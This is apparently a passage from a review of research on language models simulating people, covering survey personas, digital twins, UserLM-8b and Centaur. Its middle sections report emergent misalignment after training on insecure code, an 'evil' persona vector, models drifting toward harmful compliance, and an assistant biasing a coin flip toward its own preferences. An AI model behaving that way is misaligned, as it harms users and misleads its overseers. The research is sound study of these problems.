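*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) suggests that a model answers much as one would expect from someone with a given profile, and does so far more consistently than real people with that profile. This fits both the successes and the failures, because such answers can preserve the order of groups and the direction of a difference while losing most of the exceptions.

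Models sometimes make groups look more alike than they are, rather than exaggerating their differences. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that models kept differences in people's circumstances but flattened or even reversed differences in attitudes, especially between religious and ethnic groups. In SimBench, models also had difficulty with religion. Their scores were about 10 points lower when a group was described by how religious it is than when they predicted the general population, and about 1 point lower when it was described by gender. The researchers had picked questions on which groups differ a lot, so these losses are probably near the upper end. Models may exaggerate attitudes people widely associate with a group, such as partisan ones, and miss those that are less well known, but none of these studies tested that directly.

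Adding demographics to a prompt may improve some answers and worsen others. Taday Morocho and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, found that it barely changed most answers but badly distorted answers to a few questions and for some underrepresented groups. *Necessary for What?* concludes that real respondents' records improve estimates for whole populations and subgroups only slightly. It also concludes that, with openly available models, most of this gain remains when census data or invented personas replace the records.

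### Predicting particular people

Peng and colleagues ran what is probably the hardest test of digital twins. They built the twins from a public dataset of some 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and luxury goods, and gave the twins the same questions. The main model was GPT-4.1, from April 2025. They compared the twins' answers with the people's on 164 outcomes, a few of which have no accuracy score because they lacked a fixed scale.

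| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers without a model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None, GPT-4.1's own guess | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Giving the twins 500 of a person's answers, rather than no information, raised accuracy by less than two points. The correlation more than doubled, to 0.20, so the answers did help the twins capture some of the differences between people, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' average answer to a question was only about as reliable as the average from ten real people.

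They describe five distortions:

- **Too little individuality:** the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of GPT-4.1 without a profile than to those of the real person.
- **Stereotyping:** the twins also answered more like simulations based on demographics alone than like the people they represented.
- **Unequal accuracy:** the twins were more accurate for people who were better educated, richer or politically moderate.
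- **Ideological bias:** the twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of algorithms in hiring.
- **Too much rationality:** the twins knew the right answers to factual questions that people got wrong, and were less prone to some common biases.

The last of these has an exception. People tend to stick with whatever option comes preselected. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic, widely published version of the experiment but not in a new one, just as success on the familiar Sally and Anne stories did not carry over to unfamiliar versions. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had picked up the classic result from its training text.

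Ahn and colleagues compared this set of published predictions and three others with the average answer. They also subtracted each question's average from all the answers to that question and measured how much of the remaining difference between people the models explained.

| Source of the answers | Model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Individual differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
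| Peng's new studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| The original 500-question dataset | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| US election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies | Qwen2.5-14B, trained on other studies | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The average answer was more accurate than the models in every comparison. Calculating it requires real answers to the question, so it isn't a practical alternative to simulation for a new question. But the average contains no information specific to any individual, so the result still counts against the claim that the models can simulate particular people.

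Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61 percent of the variation around the average is stable rather than unpredictable noise, based on 49 questions that participants in the original dataset had answered twice, about four weeks apart. Only a small part of this stable variation came from people who give higher answers in general. Most was specific to the question, as when somebody likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58 percent.

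The models did better on some kinds of questions than on others. GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a quarter of the question-specific differences on ten questions about support for government policies, but less than 1 percent on the 29 questions outside that task. A person's party and ideology help predict their view of a policy, but are little help in predicting how they will respond to a puzzle about framing or probability.

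This may explain why Park's results look so much better. Park and colleagues have rerun their simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and added surveys as a source. They had 1,052 participants and withheld the answers to the questions they were testing. For the General Social Survey, they counted exact matches:

| Source of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
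| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The combined simulation's accuracy was two thirds of the way from the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer to the rate at which people repeat their own answers. The simulation also reversed two of the distortions Peng reported. It agreed more often with the real person (73 percent) than with a simulation that had no information about them (64 percent), and it leaned toward the person's answers rather than the demographic stereotype.

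The newer model can't be the main reason, because with demographics alone Opus 5.5 did hardly better than guessing the most common answer. The relevance of the information seems to matter more. Park's interviews covered people's lives and their views on society, which the General Social Survey also covers. The researchers removed questions that overlapped substantially, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Peng's twins had to answer questions on subjects that their profiles often didn't cover.

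The improvement did not extend to participants' choices in five economic games played with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. No version of the simulation predicted people's choices more accurately than the average choice did, and using interviews and surveys did not significantly change the error. For five published experiments, the simulations predicted the relative sizes of the effects fairly well, with a correlation of 0.92, but even the combined version typically predicted effects about five times too large. The number of participants an experiment needs falls with the square of the expected effect, so a researcher who planned a study from these simulations might recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed.

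### Which settings change the result

More information about a person usually helps a model predict their answers, but not in proportion to the amount. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of facts in a profile on three survey topics, accuracy rose with more facts and then levelled off, because a fifth of the facts contained about half of the useful information. A half-length profile that favoured the informative facts kept around 80 percent of the useful information, while a randomly chosen half kept about 45 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in predicting religious attitudes even tended to fall as the profile grew. In Park's study, discarding 80 percent of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

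Larger models generally did better in SimBench, and in Wang's tests they made better use of long profiles. But the frontier models in Chen's study exaggerated demographic differences at least as much as the smallest Llama did, so a larger model cannot be relied on to reduce stereotyping. Step-by-step reasoning, which helps with many false-belief stories, did not help much here. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SimBench score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it reasoned first, and o4-mini's rose by about a point with greater reasoning effort. Wang and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for reasoning versions of models. SimBench's developers suggest that reasoning leads a model to deliberate over questions that people answer on instinct.

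Additional training on people's answers has had mixed results. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, which raised its accuracy from 69.0 to 75.2 percent. Peng's team trained GPT-4.1 on the original 500-question dataset and then tested it on the new studies. According to Ahn and colleagues, the spread of its answers grew from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but it became worse at telling individuals apart. Unlike Peng's model, Park's had seen how other people answered the questions it was tested on.

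In Wang's tests, simulating more people stopped noticeably improving the match to the population at between 50 and 100 individuals. Beyond that, a larger sample reduces random variation but not the model's systematic errors, so a synthetic poll of 10,000 people may look very precise and still be 12 points off.

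## How training after pretraining changes the ability to imitate people

Nearly all the failures described so far were observed in models trained as assistants. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text by any writer, while post-training rewards it for replying as one helpful and knowledgeable character. Post-training could therefore be why a simulated voter knows too much or sounds like every other simulated voter. SimBench's comparison of base and post-trained models already suggested that post-training has mixed effects on simulation.

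### One character among many

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an account of post-training called the persona selection model. They argue that a model learns to simulate many personas in pretraining, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, "the Assistant", whose replies appear in the chat. They distinguish this character from the network that produces its words, much as janus distinguished simulacra from the simulator.

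According to this account, training a model to give a certain answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give it. This would explain why models trained to put security flaws into code have gone on to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. When researchers kept the flawed code but changed the prompts so that the user asked for flaws, the harmful behavior in unrelated conversations did not appear. That would fit the account, since someone who writes bad code on request need not be malicious. The account would also explain why a model trained to use outdated names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the 19th century.

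Assistants also sometimes describe themselves as human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues also describe a Claude model that promised to deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. They think this happens because the Assistant is built from mostly human personas. The promise to wear a blazer is hard to explain as a stock phrase, but the sugar example is weak evidence because "our ancestors" is common in writing about diet and a model could reproduce it without representing any character.

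### Traits and roles as directions

If post-training selects among existing personas, there should be signs of this inside the models, and persona vectors may be one. Chen and colleagues (not the Chen who studied synthetic users) described them in 2025, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method. From a plain-language description of a trait, software generates responses that show the trait and responses that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average internal activity in the two groups. Adding it to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

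This worked for traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Marks and colleagues report that the same vectors were involved whether the trait came from a prompt or from further training. The "evil" vector could also be broken down into more specific features, such as ones for insults and psychological manipulation, which respond to examples of these in pretraining text. Other researchers have since made vectors for both ends of each of the Big Five personality traits and combined them. Researchers can use these vectors to make a simulated person more extraverted, for example, but that doesn't show that the result behaves as extraverted people do.

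Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant's place among other characters. They had three openly available assistants (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five different prompts. Averaging the internal activity over the answers gave vectors for the roles. In all three models, the direction along which these vectors differed most had bards, ghosts and tricksters towards one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The ordinary assistant was almost at the consultants' extreme. Lu and colleagues then defined the axis more directly:

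Assistant Axis = average activity as the ordinary assistant − average activity across all fully played roles

They tested it on 50 roles close to the Assistant's end. Without intervention, the models typically still identified as an AI when told to play one of these roles. When Qwen was told that it was a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a large language model. When they pushed it away from the Assistant, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When they pushed it further, it began to talk about praying to the god of the code. The same push made Gemma more likely to invent a nonhuman identity than a human one, so moving a model away from the Assistant does not reliably make it imitate a person.

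The unmodified answers show a risk in using language models to simulate professionals. A model may accept the role of lawyer but still answer as a language model offering legal advice.

The axis seems to originate in pretraining. Lu and colleagues took it from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they continued openings such as "My job is to". When pushed towards the Assistant, the base models produced supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, more often and speakers with a religious purpose less often. Gemma's base version also had nearly the same main directions as its assistant version. This second finding is not fully independent evidence, because the base model was reading answers written by the assistant version, and similar text may produce similar activity in both.

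Post-training holds a model only loosely at the Assistant's end. In simulated conversations, all three models stayed close to it while helping with code or editing text, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. A model's position depended mostly on the latest message. Requests to write in a particular voice also moved it away, so prompting a model to play someone has some effect on its internal state.

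Lu and colleagues see this drift as a safety problem because models far from the Assistant were more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their remedy stops the model's activity along the axis from falling below a set level. It cut harmful responses to prompts that assign a dangerous persona by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of general ability. They did not test how it affects ordinary role play, and keeping a model close to the Assistant may well make it worse at playing other characters.

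### Fine-tuning as evidence about the author

A stronger version of the account says that further training does nothing except update probabilities. After pretraining, a model in effect gives weights to the possible authors of a text, as in Andreas's picture. A training example, in which response y follows prompt x, then acts as evidence about who is speaking:

new weight of author z ∝ old weight of z × p(y | x, z)

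The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to one. Suppose there are only three possible characters for the Assistant, and the model trains on an example in which it adds a security flaw that nobody asked for. With invented numbers, the update looks like this:

| Possible character | Weight before | Chance of adding the flaw | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 90% | 0.1% | 9% |
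| Careless programmer | 9% | 5% | 43% |
| Malicious programmer | 1% | 50% | 48% |

The malicious character goes from very unlikely to the most likely of the three, and it would behave badly in other conversations too. If the user had asked for the flaw, all three characters might be about equally likely to supply it, so their probabilities would hardly change.

On this view, a post-trained model still only predicts text, but its predictions about what the Assistant is like have changed. Marks and colleagues think this is somewhat too strong, partly because of evidence about what networks learn. Comparisons of models before and after post-training have found a small share of new internal features, under 1 percent in one study, which often relate to things like refusing requests. Small models trained on hard chess puzzles also seem to have gained a new ability. The reason most relevant to simulation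 comes from an experiment with a coin.

### The coin flip

The prompt is an unfinished message from a human who will give Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the model must calculate the probability of rolling a total of 7 with two dice. If it lands tails, the model must write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stops just before the human reports the result, and the model has to continue it. Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent.

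Marks and colleagues repeated this with 50 prompts that paired five tasks the model tends to prefer with five it tends to avoid, and swapped which task went with heads. Sonnet 4.5 consistently favoured the coin result that led to the preferred task. Its base model typically stayed around 50 percent.

If post-training had only changed the model's estimate of the Assistant's character, the model should still have given about even odds to the human reporting heads or tails from a fair coin. But the Assistant's preferences affected the prediction, even though the Assistant isn't speaking at that point and its preferences have no influence on coins.

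The Assistant's preferences may therefore still affect what a model writes when it is writing as someone else. A simulated customer or voter may lean towards whatever the Assistant favours, even if the prompt describes that person well and the text sounds nothing like an assistant. All the simulated people would lean the same way, so adding more of them would not cancel the error. The ideological bias of Peng's digital twins would fit this explanation, though it could also have come from the pretraining text.

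The coin also shows that the influence can extend to events. A researcher who simulates a negotiation might check that both parties speak in character but fail to notice that lucky breaks keep happening, or that deals succeed too often. Comparing the assistant with its base model, if that is available, could reveal this.

We don't know how much of this carries over to ordinary surveys. The result comes from one model and its base version. The disliked task in the published example is also dangerous, and post-trained models avoid dangerous material even in text that isn't their own side of a conversation. When Marks and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no conversation around it, the model always changed the subject. This avoidance could produce much of the coin result but have little effect on a survey question about public transport.

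### How complete the account is

Marks and colleagues are confident that personas are an important part of how assistants behave, but unsure how much of that behavior personas leave unexplained. At one end of the range they describe, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. Between these, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for instance to whichever one keeps the user engaged, even though no character has that aim.

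The coin flip doesn't show whether the network itself acquired the Assistant's preferences, the Assistant's traits spread to other characters, or the model learned to continue stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. A researcher simulating people would get a biased result in all three cases.

Other evidence suggests that much of the base model survives. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a programmer's notebook file instead of writing a poem, much as a base model might. Perhaps researchers could recover some of the base model's range by presenting an interview as a plain document. Marks and colleagues did not test whether such text resembles real people's answers more closely. The Assistant's preferences showed up outside its own turn in the coin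 flip, so they might also affect the interview.

Critics of the persona selection model have objected that it explains results too easily after the fact. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so the model could also have been used to explain the result if training on flawed code had produced a merely sloppy assistant. The weights in the table above depend on how often careless programmers are assumed to add the flaw. If they would add it 30 percent of the time instead of 5, the malicious character ends up with a weight of 15 percent and the careless one with 82. The malicious character's weight still rises well above its original 1 percent, so the model does predict the direction of the change, which is essentially the reply to the objection. But nobody has measured the numbers needed to predict the size of the change, and successful predictions made in advance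 would be much better evidence than explanations of known results.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from inside models has its own bias. Researchers may recognize features that carry over from pretraining more easily than ones that post-training created, which would make models look more persona-like than they are. The supporting work is also not fully independent, since Jack Lindsey is an author of both the persona selection model and *The Assistant Axis*. The account may describe future models less well, because developers are doing increasing amounts of post-training. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the account becoming less accurate during 2025, but they call this an intuitive impression.

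### Training a model to be the user

If assistants imitate people badly because developers trained them to be assistants, then training a base model on the human side of conversations should help. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 8B, a small base model, using about 344,000 conversations between real people and ChatGPT. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted, without the details. The trained model, UserLM-8b, writes the user's next message from such a summary and the conversation so far, and outputs a special marker when the user would stop.

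Naous and colleagues tested UserLM-8b on PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations with chatbots. Their overall measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, or in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4 on what users wrote, compared with 36.3 for the assistant version of Llama 3 8B and 40.9 for the untrained base version. So the base model was no better than the assistant at predicting these users, and it gained an advantage only when Naous and colleagues trained it for that task.

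Models that began as assistants ended up with higher perplexity than models that began as base models, even though both were then trained in the same way on hundreds of thousands of conversations written by real users. Some effect of the assistant training evidently remained. Among the models that began as assistants, the 8B model had higher perplexity than the 1B model (27.3 against 18.5).

Naous and colleagues also compared UserLM-8b with assistants they had told to act as users, be brief, spread information over several messages and make occasional typos.

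| Measure | GPT-4o-mini as user | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in first messages | 66% | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Words copied from the summary | 9.7% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Stopping when the real user stopped (score out of 100) | 15 | 1 | 64 | – |
| Rated as human by a detector of AI text | 0% | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Staying in the role of user | 80% | 39% | 94% | – |
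| Keeping to the original goal | 89% | 71% | 95% | – |

Naous and colleagues tested whether a simulator stayed in its role as a user. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A real user who had just asked the question would be unlikely to supply the answer, but GPT-4o did so in most cases. It went back to giving help even though it had been told to play somebody who needed it.

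GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three of these six measures and better on the other three, so the stronger assistant was not reliably better or worse at simulating users. These results support a milder claim than Naous and colleagues' conclusion that better assistants make worse simulators. A high rating from the detector may show only that UserLM-8b doesn't write like an assistant, because such detectors mainly learn to recognize assistants' style.

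An assistant's measured performance depends on which model simulates the user. A GPT-4o assistant completed 74.6 percent of a set of maths and programming tasks when GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4 percent when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic, and in some ways it probably is, since real users leave things out and explain themselves badly. But UserLM-8b also added demands that were not part of the task, such as a ban on certain programming functions. Naous and colleagues did not have real people attempt the same tasks with the same assistant, so the completion rate with real users could be above or below 57 percent.

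UserLM-8b also imitates users in general and has no way to imitate a particular person or a member of a particular group. Naous and colleagues leave that for later work.

### Centaur and ten million choices

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a model on people's decisions instead of their messages. They collected 160 psychology experiments with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. In a typical task, a participant repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and sees what it pays. They then added a small set of weights to Llama 3.1 70B, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number, and trained them on this text. The loss counted only the tokens that record a person's choice, whereas in ordinary assistant training it counts only the assistant's words.

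*Nature* published a later version in July 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, but the scores below come from the 2024 preprint. They are average losses, so lower is better. The last column gives the scores of models that psychologists designed for each task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
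| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to the choice the person made, compared with 56 percent for Llama. That is a solid gain for so little added training. The specialized models, each built on a theory of how people learn or weigh risks, beat Centaur in only one experiment.

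The other three tests require progressively more generalization. In the second, participants chose between magic carpets, while the training data had the same decision problem with spaceships. The third used three slot machines, while the training data included experiments with two and with more than three, but none with three. Both tests are fairly close to the training data. The fourth, on logical reasoning, is further from it, because Binz and colleagues left all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data. Centaur improved on Llama there too, but its loss of 1.65 means it typically gave people's actual answers a probability of only 19 percent.

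All these scores measure how well a model predicts a person's next choice when given that person's previous choices. Simulation is harder because the model has to continue from its own choices, so errors can build up. Binz and colleagues tested simulation on three tasks. In one, people differ in whether they plan ahead or repeat what was rewarded, and Centaur's simulated participants showed a similar mixture. In another, Centaur had to predict the moves of a human or an artificial player in economic games. It was right 64 percent of the time about the humans and 35 percent about the artificial player, and human participants had shown the same pattern.

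### Doubts about what Centaur learned

Musslick (2025) accepts that Centaur is a significant step in predicting behaviour, but concludes that it is not yet a reliable simulator of participants. In his view, a simulator has to reproduce known effects across many tasks and work for experiments nobody has run. It does not have to work the way people do, just as AlphaFold is useful to biologists even though it predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

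According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025) reports in Science that it recalled too many digits and gave superhuman reaction times. Centaur could recall so many digits because a language model can look back at everything in its prompt, while a person has to hold the list in mind. A simulated participant with a perfect memory would give wrong results in any experiment where forgetting matters, even if it predicts people's choices between slot machines well.

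In their preprint *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) examine whether Centaur understands its tasks at all. Its high scores across 160 experiments could come from understanding or from superficial statistical cues, so they systematically changed its input to find out which. They conclude that Centaur has a fundamental limitation in understanding instructions. Such cues are plentiful when a model can see a participant's earlier choices. For example, someone who has picked the left machine nine times in a row will probably pick it again, and a model can predict this without knowing what the machines are or what the participant is trying to earn.

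Several other critics mainly dispute the claim that Centaur is a model of human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method would fit any sufficiently regular data, human or not. Centaur's poor predictions of the artificial player don't refute this, because Binz and colleagues had trained it on human data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to inferring human-like processes from the match between the model's answers and people's alone. *Centaur: A model without a theory* is also sceptical, but values the collection of experiments for training and testing models.

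These objections are serious for a theory of the mind, but less so for a tool that only has to match people's responses. They matter for simulation when the task changes, because there is no particular reason to expect a model that relied on regularities in the old tasks to be right about a new one.

### New people and new tasks

Training on human behaviour seems to carry over to new people. UserLM-8b predicted users in PRISM, a different collection of conversations from the one it was trained on, and Centaur predicted participants it had never seen. Both also handled moderate changes in content. But PRISM, like UserLM-8b's training data, consists of people typing to chatbots, and Centaur's new experiments used the same kind of written transcript as its training data, with the choices marked. Neither test shows how well the models predict people when the format also changes.

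Training digital twins on survey answers improved predictions for individuals in Park's study, where the training data covered the test questions, but not in Peng's, where the questions were new. Training can apparently teach a model how people in general respond to a kind of task, and how much they differ, without teaching it how a particular person will respond to something outside the training data.

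## Why the ability is uneven

Post-training accounts for part of the unevenness, but some of it must start earlier. The GPT-3 base models that Sap and colleagues tested were near chance on questions about characters' beliefs, and the base version of Llama 3 8B predicted real chatbot users no better than its assistant version did. Four features of pretraining could be responsible: it gives little reward for tracking beliefs, it favours familiar material, it doesn't label the causes of behaviour, and its text records only part of what people do. These explanations are compatible, but they predict somewhat different failures.

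### A small reward for tracking beliefs

Suppose that one token in 1,000 depends on where a character thinks something is. Suppose also that a simple shortcut, "the person looks in the old place", is right 95 percent of the time. In the other cases the character saw the move, heard about it, or can see the object from the door. A model that relies on the shortcut, and is no more confident in it than it should be, has an average loss on such a token of

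−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits

| What the model does | Loss on the token (bits) | Contribution to the average loss per token (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly between two places | 1.00 | 0.0010 |
| Uses the shortcut | 0.29 | 0.0003 |
| Tracks the belief perfectly | 0 | 0 |

Tracking the belief therefore saves at most 0.29 bits on that token compared with the shortcut, or 0.0003 bits per token overall. A spelling convention that saves 0.1 bits on one token in 50 would save seven times as much overall.

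Rarity alone can't fully explain the problem, because models learn plenty of facts that matter for far fewer than one token in 1,000. But a fact such as a birth date saves many bits when it comes up, since nothing else in the text predicts it. Tracking beliefs improves predictions only slightly, because a shortcut works nearly as well. If the shortcut failed in half of all cases, it would be useless, and tracking beliefs would save a whole bit each time.

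How much a small reward matters depends on the order in which networks learn things. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, learned in order of how often the training text calls for them. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds the assumption that a network learns a skill only if the text contains some minimum number of tokens that use it. Repeating the same text doesn't help. If the minimum were a million tokens, a network could learn the shortcut in the example from a billion tokens of text, but it would need 20 billion to learn the exceptions, which come up only once in 20,000 tokens.

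Belief tracking should then appear late in pretraining, and only in models with enough capacity and enough text. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with stories such as one in which David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. They used OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of models whose developers published copies saved throughout pretraining. The Pythia models, trained on roughly a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models, stayed at chance whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model also stayed at chance. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, towards the end of the main phase of pretraining. On the test in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), OLMo 2 rose above chance after 12.5 percent of its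 training data, about 25 times as much as it needed for grammar.

This is unusually direct evidence about pretraining, since most of these models had no later training. But the larger ones seem to have learned another shortcut. At the end of the main phase, they beat chance on false beliefs only when the last sentence began "David thinks the wine is in the", and did worse than chance when it began "David goes to get the wine from the". Late in training, the largest model also suddenly got worse at stories in which David had watched the move, if the sentence contained "thinks". Writers probably use "thinks" more often for people who are mistaken, so treating the word as a sign of a false belief would lower the loss without requiring a model to work out who saw what. The same model favoured the garage when the sentence was about what Marta thinks, although she had moved the wine herself. GPT-3.5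 had made the same mistake about Mark and the cat.

Frequency alone may not determine the order of learning. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes rival accounts in which a network learns a complex skill only after its components. OLMo 2's development partly fits these accounts, because the largest model could report where an object started and ended before it did well on questions about beliefs. However, it never learned to report reliably who had put the object where it started. Someone working out David's belief from the events would need to know who did, so the model probably reached some of its right answers in another way.

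### Familiar tasks and likely answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that we should try to understand a language model through the problem it was trained to solve, much as biologists explain an animal's memory by what it needs to remember. A system trained to predict internet text should do better at tasks that are common in that text. It should also do better when the right answer is likely text, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task.

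They tested this mostly with simple puzzles. In a shift cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along in the alphabet. Internet users often hide spoilers with a shift of 13, which is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. Given a sentence in the common cipher, GPT-4 correctly decoded it as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence in the rare cipher, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Other comparisons with GPT-4 show the same pattern:

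| Task | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Likely sentence: 51% | Unlikely sentence: 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Likely answer: 97% | Unlikely answer: 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Common variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |
| Encoding a shift cipher | Likely input: 21% | Unlikely input: 11% |

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of likely answers with Bayes' rule:

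p(answer | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | answer) × p(answer)

If a model could determine from the prompt exactly which answer fits, that answer's general likelihood would not matter. When it can't, answers that are more likely in general have an advantage. The claim is that the network's behaviour should resemble the result of this calculation, not that the network actually carries it out.

The rule could explain why models get altered false-belief stories wrong. Suppose characters in false-belief stories look in the old place 19 times out of 20, and a model's reading of the details in an altered story favours the new place by 5 to 1. The odds are then 19 to 5 for the old place, so the model gives the old place a probability of 79 percent even though it detected the change. If step-by-step reasoning strengthened the reading to 100 to 1, that probability would fall to 16 percent. Reasoning that never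 mentions what the character can see would leave it at 79 percent.

McCoy and colleagues did not study social reasoning, but several findings about how models simulate people fit their account. Models generally do better on standard stories than on altered ones, and Peng's digital twins showed the default effect in its classic form but not in a new experiment. Reasoning models do better on McCoy's puzzles but show the same pattern. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview on ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. The model did about equally well on common and rare tasks until the researchers made them harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with the same letter, it was better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in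 reverse.

Familiarity does not explain every result. GPT-4 did better on Pi's transparent-container stories when they stated that the character recognized the contents, although this did not make the stories more like the standard test. Almost any wrong answer can also seem likely in hindsight, so the explanation needs a separate measure of how common a story or answer is. Researchers can estimate this for ciphers by searching web text, but it is much harder to estimate for a type of social situation.

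### Hidden causes without labels

In 2022, Andreas argued that language models fail to portray a coherent person partly because nothing in the training text labels a writer's beliefs and aims. Earlier research had found that programs learning grammar from unlabelled sentences often infer the wrong hidden structure, and that even tens of labelled examples can help dramatically. Andreas thought that labelling some documents with their authors' beliefs and goals might similarly help language models.

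He also described two limits of models at the time. They could take in only a few thousand tokens at once, too few to describe everything a person believes and wants. They did a fixed amount of computation per token, whereas programs for planning actions usually search through many possibilities for as long as necessary. Writing out intermediate steps would help, but the steps would use up tokens needed to describe the person.

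Both limits have loosened considerably. Park's simulations could draw on two-hour interviews and surveys, and reasoning models can write long chains of steps before answering. But Peng's twins gained little from 500 answers, and Park's simulations lost little when the researchers discarded most of each interview, which suggests that space was not the main obstacle to simulating individuals. Extra computation has helped more with stories about beliefs than with survey answers.

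Most pretraining text has no labels for what its writers believed or wanted, so models should be better at inferring traits that show often and clearly in the text. Researchers have found roughly this. Neural networks easily learned to detect the sentiment of reviews, and GPT-4.1-mini captured differences between individuals much better on questions about government policy, where party and ideology are strong clues, than on other questions.

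UserLM-8b may greatly outperform its base model partly because its training conversations were labeled with summaries of what each user wanted. However, training on hundreds of thousands of real conversations would presumably have helped even without the summaries.

Labels are not always necessary, though. Without them, Shai's small transformers recovered the hidden states of simple processes, and Andreas's own network identified its encyclopedia authors. In natural text, the effect of missing labels is also hard to separate from that of the small reward, because a belief that leaves few traces also affects few tokens.

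### What people leave out of text

Some people write almost nothing, and even those who write a great deal leave out most of what they do. Hu and colleagues point out that text can understate how often common things happen, which is called reporting bias. A model may then assign a low probability to a description of something completely predictable in real life.

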